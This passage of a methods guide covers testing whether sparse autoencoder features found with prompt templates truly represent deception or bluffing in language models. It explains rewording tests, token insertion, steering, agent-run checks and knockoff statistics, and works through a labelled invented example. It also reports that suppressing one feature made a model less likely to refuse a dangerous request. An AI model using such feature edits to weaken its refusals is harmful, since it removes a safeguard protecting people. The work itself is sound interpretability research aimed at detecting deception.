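Good results on synthetic data would not guarantee good results on a real model. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso describe their benchmark as a lower bound, because a method that fails under such favourable conditions is unlikely to work on a real model. The rarest features in its standard settings have a base rate of about one firing in 2,000 samples, which is more frequent than many narrow concepts, so a test with these settings would probably underestimate false discards. The artificial features also have no words attached to them, so Chanin could not test automatic labelling on this data.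 A token check could not be tested on it either, so its errors have to be measured with hand labels on real text.

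## Testing the features that the screen leaves in doubt

In the example with a thousand candidates, 161 features passed the lenient threshold but failed the strict one, and their entropies were not enough to tell which were real. Six follow-up tests can help decide. It makes sense to start with those that take the least work, because a handful of new prompts is often enough, while the last tests require large amounts of text or changes to the model's activations.

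### Changing the content or the wording

The easiest test is to keep the template and change the content so that the concept disappears. Suppose a template ends with "Tell the buyer that the car is in perfect condition." If the sentence before it is "The engine block is cracked", following the instruction means lying. If it is "The car has passed every inspection", following the instruction means telling the truth. A feature with about the same value on both versions follows the template, while a feature that fires only on the first may follow the concept. A crossed design already includes both versions, so the researcher only has to look up the averages.

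The content has to come before the words on which the feature fires. In "You must hide from the user that the battery overheats", the activation at "hide from" is the same whatever fact follows, because the model has not processed the fact yet, so a real concealment feature that fires there would look like an artifact. Conversely, a feature that responds to a word in the content, such as "cracked", could look like a real concealment feature, so the test should use several different facts.

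The next test keeps the content and changes the template. The researcher writes several paraphrases of each prompt without its distinctive words and computes how much of the gap between deceptive and honest prompts remains:

$$r_i = \frac{\bar a_i^{+}(\text{new}) - \bar a_i^{-}(\text{new})}{\bar a_i^{+}(\text{old}) - \bar a_i^{-}(\text{old})}$$

Here $\bar a_i^{+}$ is the feature's average peak activation on deceptive prompts and $\bar a_i^{-}$ is its average peak activation on honest ones. A value near 1 suggests a concept feature, and a value near 0 suggests an artifact. Subtracting the honest average matters because a new wording can raise the feature's activation on both versions.

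Paraphrases can mislead by changing the concept. For example, "Let the buyer assume that the engine is fine" turns a lie into an omission, so a narrow feature for outright lies should not activate on it. Someone who doesn't know the feature's activation values should therefore read the paraphrases and remove any that changed the meaning.

Running the held-back templates takes just as little computing, but they provide an independent test only once. If a researcher adjusts the threshold after seeing the results, the templates become part of the selection process. They are better saved for features that have passed the first two tests. A concept feature should separate deceptive from honest prompts in most of the held-back templates that express its concept. A narrow concept may appear in only a few templates, so the researcher should list them before running the test. Otherwise, the test will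 penalize a bluffing feature for not firing in a doctor template that doesn't involve bluffing.

A small held-back set also lets some artifacts through. With five held-back templates, about three of 90 artifacts would pass if each one's cue occurs in half of all deceptive wordings.

### Robustness on one grammatical task

*From Correlation to Cause* includes tests like these in a five-stage method: stating in advance what would count as success, extracting candidate features, testing them by intervention, checking their robustness, and measuring how well they work as monitors. The paper applies the method to GPT-2 small on sentences such as "When Mary and Tom went to the store, Tom gave a drink to", which the model should continue with "Mary". It trained an SAE with 1,024 features on the activations at the final "to" in 2,000 such sentences. Ten of the features fire mainly when one particular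 name is the recipient.

The robustness stage changes one part of the sentence at a time. With new places and objects, removing a feature lowered the lead of the right name over the wrong one by 0.79 on average, almost as much as the 0.89 on the original sentences. With new names, however, none of the ten features was the strongest for any of the eight names. Three other features were strongest instead, including one that fired most strongly for Anna, Mark, Tim and Kate. The original ten features are therefore much narrower than a label like "the recipient of an object" would suggest.

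The last change turned the sentence into "After Mary and Tom arrived at the store, it was Tom who handed a drink to". All ten features kept firing, with average values of 27 to 44 instead of 28 to 52. But the average effect of removing one fell to 0.42, and the effect for the name Sid fell from 0.85 to 0.08. The model still solved the task about as well as before, so it evidently relied less on these features in the new frame. A feature can therefore pass a paraphrase test and still lose much of its influence on the output.

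The evidence that the features follow the recipient in the new frame is incomplete. Both frames end in "to", which is where the SAE takes its activations, and the reported values cover only sentences in which the feature's name is the recipient. In a separate monitoring test, the features detected their names perfectly in the new frame, with a ROC-AUC of 1.00, but the negative examples did not contain the name. A feature that fired whenever Mary appeared, as giver or recipient, would get the same score.

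### Inserting the suspected words into unrelated text

When the token check points to a phrase, the researcher can insert it into a few hundred texts unrelated to the concept. If the feature fires about as strongly on these texts as on the original prompts, the phrase alone is enough to activate it. Many of the reasoning candidates in the study by Ma and colleagues failed this test.

Inserting the whole phrase is best, since a feature for "hide from" may not fire on "hide" alone. Ma and colleagues allowed for this with a version of the test that inserts tokens together with the words that often precede them. The phrase should not go at the start of the text, where features for the first position can fire on any word. The researcher can also insert other words of the same length into the same texts for comparison, because any insertion disrupts a sentence.

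A strong response is weak evidence if the inserted words themselves express the concept. The lack of a response is also weak evidence, because a feature for a layout or a sentence pattern will not respond to single phrases, and a feature that needs two cues at once may not either.

### Finding the concept in other text

Prompts written for a test may share patterns that nobody noticed, so the next step is to look at text from books, websites and conversations. The researcher can take a random sample of the places where the feature fires, not just the strongest, and count how many express the concept. The researcher should also collect passages that express the concept and count how many activate the feature. Both counts are low for an artifact. They should be high for a narrow feature if the researcher has described its concept narrowly enough.

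The second search takes much more work when a concept is rare. If it occurs in one sentence in 10,000, finding 50 examples means going through about half a million sentences. A keyword search is much faster, but it mostly finds the usual wording, and the search is meant to find examples worded differently. A language model can sort the sentences, provided someone checks a sample of its decisions.

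Generating the text takes less work than finding it. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* collects 15 excerpts that activate a feature, each with ten tokens on either side of the firing token. It then prompts GPT-4.1-mini with the excerpts, marking the firing tokens but giving no label for the feature, to generate roughly ten similar texts. The feature's sensitivity is the share of these new texts that activate it.

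In an SAE with a million features for Gemma 2 2B, the study found 1,347 features whose automatic labels scored at least 0.9. Of these, 82 fired on no more than half of the newly generated texts, and 23 on no more than a fifth. Poorly generated texts do not seem to be the main reason for these failures. When people compared 62 of the texts that failed to activate a feature with that feature's real examples, they rated 79% indistinguishable, compared with 83% for excerpts that did activate the feature. Features were less sensitive in wider SAEs, averaging 0.92 to 0.94 with 65,000 features and 0.85 to 0.87 with a million.

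These results cover only the 2,061 of 10,000 sampled features in the large SAE that passed the study's filters. The filters also affect the scores. Across 112 smaller SAEs, average sensitivity rose from 0.83 to 0.98 when the study excluded features that often failed on their shortened examples.

High sensitivity does not help tell artifacts from concepts. GPT-4.1-mini has instructions to preserve whatever all the examples have in common. If all 15 contain "hide from", the new texts will too, and a feature for the phrase will score close to 1. A researcher could instead ask for texts that express the same idea without any distinctive word from the examples. But then the language model has to identify the idea, which the study deliberately avoided. In preliminary experiments, giving the model automatic descriptions of the features made the new texts less likely to activate them.

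Low sensitivity can have a harmless cause too. In about 30% of the generated texts, five or fewer tokens came before the place where the feature should fire, and failures were more common in those texts. Asking for a longer lead-in would help.

### Removing or amplifying the feature

The most resource-intensive test is steering, which means changing the feature inside the model and reading what the model then writes. Steering uses the feature's direction but not its encoder weights, which determine when the feature fires. Two features with the same direction and different encoder weights would steer the model identically, even if one fired on deception and the other on the word "secretly". A successful steering test therefore shows how the direction affects the output, but not what the feature detects.

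*SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) gave SAE features of two Gemma 2 models an input score and an output score. The input score is the share of a feature's most strongly activating tokens that are among the 20 tokens it promotes most. The output score measures how much amplifying the feature after the prompt "In my experience," raises the probability of a token it promotes. In the first half of the layers, input scores tended to be high and output scores close to zero. In the last third the pattern reversed, and few features scored high on both.

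A layer 8 feature fires on the word "primary". Amplifying it moderately had no visible effect, and amplifying it strongly made the model repeat "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". A layer 22 feature promotes "hair", and amplifying it produced a fluent sentence about a girl whose hair was a mess. But its input score was 0, which means that none of the tokens it fires on most strongly were among those it promotes. Someone who saw only the steered text would call it a feature for mentions of hair.

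Selecting features by output score improves steering. In an instruction-tuned Gemma 2 model with 9 billion parameters, requiring a score of at least 0.1 raised the result on a steering benchmark from 0.293 to 0.546 in one layer and from 0.387 to 0.470 in another. Arad and colleagues report a two- to threefold gain, but that is relative to lower figures from the benchmark's own paper. A feature that passes this selection could still be an artifact. In their other experiments, Arad and colleagues measured success by how often the model wrote the tokens that the feature promotes, so a feature for "secretly" succeeds if the model writes "secretly" more often.

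A better steering test for deception would have a judge read the continuations, without knowing which came from the steered model, and decide whether anyone in them deceives someone. The evidence is stronger if steering makes deception more common even when the model cannot use the suspected words, and if steering equally strongly with random features does not. The test also needs several templates, because earlier studies cited by Hoang and colleagues found that the effect of steering varied with the input and the wording of the prompt, and was sometimes the opposite of what was intended.

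Removing a feature is somewhat more informative about what it detects, because the amount removed, $f_i\mathbf{w}_i$, depends on where the feature fires. But an effect does not prove that the feature represents a concept, since Cho and colleagues also changed the output by removing features for single words. The lack of an effect also proves little. In *From Correlation to Cause*, GPT-2 still preferred the right name on 98% of the prompts after fifteen name features were removed at once, presumably because it could compute the answer in other ways.

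### Leaving the tests to agents

Language models can now do much of this work. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) describes a system in which one agent finds features and another tests explanations of them. The first agent compares groups of prompts with a rank-sum test, corrects for the number of features, and requires a Cohen's $d$ above 0.3. The second agent writes 12 prompts that should activate the feature if a proposed explanation is right and 12 matched prompts that should not, runs them through the model, and revises the explanation up to four times. With GPT-4o mini, this took three minutes and cost about $0.006 per feature, so testing all 161 doubtful features would cost about a dollar.

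It is less clear whether the revisions improve the explanations. One of the four revised explanations ranked first for 79% of features with Gemini 2.5 Pro, 83% with Claude 4 Sonnet and 64% with GPT-4o mini. But if the four revisions and the original were equally good, a revision would rank first 80% of the time by chance. The matched controls are still worth copying, because they test whether an explanation predicts where the feature will not fire.

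In a case study on hazardous content, the system also ranks candidates by their stability under perturbations instead of "shallow lexical overlap". This is the right idea for a template screen, but the paper gives no formula and does not list the perturbations. The ratio $r_i$ could provide such a ranking if the new wordings preserve both the narrow concept and the broad one. When Marin-Llobet and Ferrando suppressed their top-ranked feature, the model became less likely to refuse a dangerous request but still refused an unrelated one. They describe only one prompt of each kind, so this is more an illustration than a test. Like steering in general, it also does not show what makes the feature fire.

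### Controlling false discoveries

Some candidates are selected by chance and are neither concept features nor artifacts. If someone tests 32,768 features at a 5% significance level, about 1,600 will pass even if none is related to the concept. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) addresses this with knockoffs, a statistical method that limits the false discovery rate, the expected share of selected features that were selected by chance.

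The method makes an artificial copy of every feature. The copies have the same correlations with each other and with the other features as the originals, but the procedure that generates them never uses the labels. A classifier then receives originals and copies together, and each feature gets the score

$$W_j = |\beta_j| - |\tilde\beta_j|$$

where $\beta_j$ is the classifier's weight on the original and $\tilde\beta_j$ its weight on the copy. For a feature that is unrelated to the label, the classifier has no reason to prefer the original, so $W_j$ is as likely to be negative as positive. The number of strongly negative scores therefore indicates how many of the strongly positive ones are accidental. To set the threshold, let $N_+(t)$ be the number of features that score at least $t$, and $N_-(t)$ the number that score $-t$ or lower. The method selects every feature that scores at least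 $\tau$, the smallest $t$ for which

$$1 + N_-(t) \le q\,N_+(t)$$

where $q$ is the false discovery rate that the researcher will accept.

Enkhbayar applied this to the 512 most active features of an SAE for Pythia-70M, using 4,096 sentences from film reviews with positive or negative labels. With $q = 0.1$, the threshold was 0.158 and 129 features passed, so at most 11 can have scored −0.158 or lower. If the copies were perfect, about 13 of the 129 selected features would be accidental on average. The copies are imperfect because Enkhbayar drew them from a normal distribution, while an SAE feature is exactly zero on many texts. Missing the threshold is also not evidence that a feature lacks relevant signal, since the classifier may have put its weight on another feature with the same information. The paper's conclusion that the other 75% of features carry no relevant signal is therefore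 unsupported.

Knockoffs protect only against chance associations, so they don't rule out template artifacts. In the original forty prompts, the phrase "hide from" occurs in every deceptive prompt and in no honest one. A feature for the phrase is therefore associated with the label, and the method would correctly count it as a discovery.

The deception feature may even do worse. In the standard version of the method, a feature counts as accidental if it adds no information about the label once all the other features are known. The phrase feature alone determines the label in the forty prompts, so the noisier deception feature adds nothing. If no other feature separates the prompts equally well, a perfect run of the method would discard the deception feature and keep the phrase feature, which is the artifact. Once a crossed design has removed the connection between template and label, knockoffs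 are useful for limiting the number of accidental candidates that go on to the other tests.

### Two flagged features

Suppose an uncrossed version of the four-family deception set has produced two candidates that the screen does not distinguish. Feature A fires in three of the five seller templates, and feature B fires in three of the five card-player templates. Each feature is equally active across its three templates, so both have a family entropy of 0 and a within-family template entropy of 1.58 bits. The researcher guesses that A represents deception in general and that B represents bluffing, because the two card-player templates where B does not fire are about hidden cards.

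The token check makes both look suspicious. Most of A's firings are on "concerned", in the phrase "as far as the buyer is concerned", and almost half of B's are on "bet" or "raise". The follow-up tests give these invented results:

| Test | Feature A | Feature B |
|---|---|---|
| Average peak on the original deceptive prompts | 7.8 | 6.1 |
| Average peak with honest content in the same templates | 7.6 | 1.2 |
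| Share of the original gap left after rewording ($r_i$) | 3% | 78% |
| Held-back templates in which it separates deceptive from honest prompts | 0 of 9 | 4 of 9 |
| Unrelated texts on which it fires after inserting its main words | 192 of 200 | 9 of 200 |
| Random firings in natural text that express the supposed concept | 3 of 50 | 41 of 50 |
| Natural examples of the supposed concept on which it fires | 2 of 100 | 58 of 100 |
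| Stories in which the model writes about the supposed concept, before and after removing the feature | 40%, 40% | 44%, 35% |

For A, the honest version of a prompt is "The brakes are new. As far as the buyer is concerned, they are new." The fact comes before the phrase, so a deception feature could have responded to it, but A's value hardly changes from the deceptive version. When the researcher rewords the deceptive prompts, A almost stops firing. These two tests would be enough to reject A as a deception feature. The later tests show that A responds to the phrase "as far as ... is concerned". It fires on the phrase in unrelated texts, and the natural text it fires on includes wording such as "as far as the court is concerned".

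For B, the deceptive prompt is "You hold a pair of twos. Bet as if nobody could beat you." Replacing the twos with four aces turns the bluff into an honest bet, and B's value drops from 6.1 to 1.2. Rewording the bluff preserves most of this gap.

The held-back set contains one template from each family and five about a tenant negotiating the rent. B works in the card-player template and in the three tenant templates where the tenant pretends to have found a cheaper flat. The researcher had noted beforehand that the other five templates contain no bluff, so B's inactivity there does not count against it. The tenant results also show that the concept is wider than card games, which the original families could not have shown.

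Inserting "bet" and "raise" into unrelated texts seldom activates B. Inserting "bluff" activates it in 130 of 200 texts, but that word expresses the concept. In natural text, B fires mostly on bluffs, though it fails to fire on 42 of 100 examples of them. Removing B makes bluffs less common in 500 stories, while removing random features that are equally active leaves the rate at 43%.

Feature A is a template artifact, and its label should become "the phrase 'as far as … is concerned'". Feature B is a narrow concept feature for bluffing. It goes back on the list with a note that it misses about two bluffs in five, so it should not be used alone to detect them.

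### What to report

A reader can only judge the surviving features if the researcher describes the screen and what it removed. A report should therefore state:

- how many families, templates and prompts the set contains, who or what wrote them, which concept conditions appear in which templates, and what the researcher held back;
- each candidate's family entropy and within-family template entropy, along with its number of firings and whether the calculation used peaks, sums or counts;
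- the tokens on which each candidate fires most, their share of its firings, and their share of all tokens in the prompts;
- the cut-off and the reason for it, and whether the researcher chose it before seeing the results, as *From Correlation to Cause* recommends for all criteria of success;
- how many candidates the screen discarded, how many fired too rarely to test, and how many of a random sample of the discarded features turned out to be real;
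- which follow-up tests the researcher ran on which features, with the prompts and the results, including the tests that a surviving feature failed.
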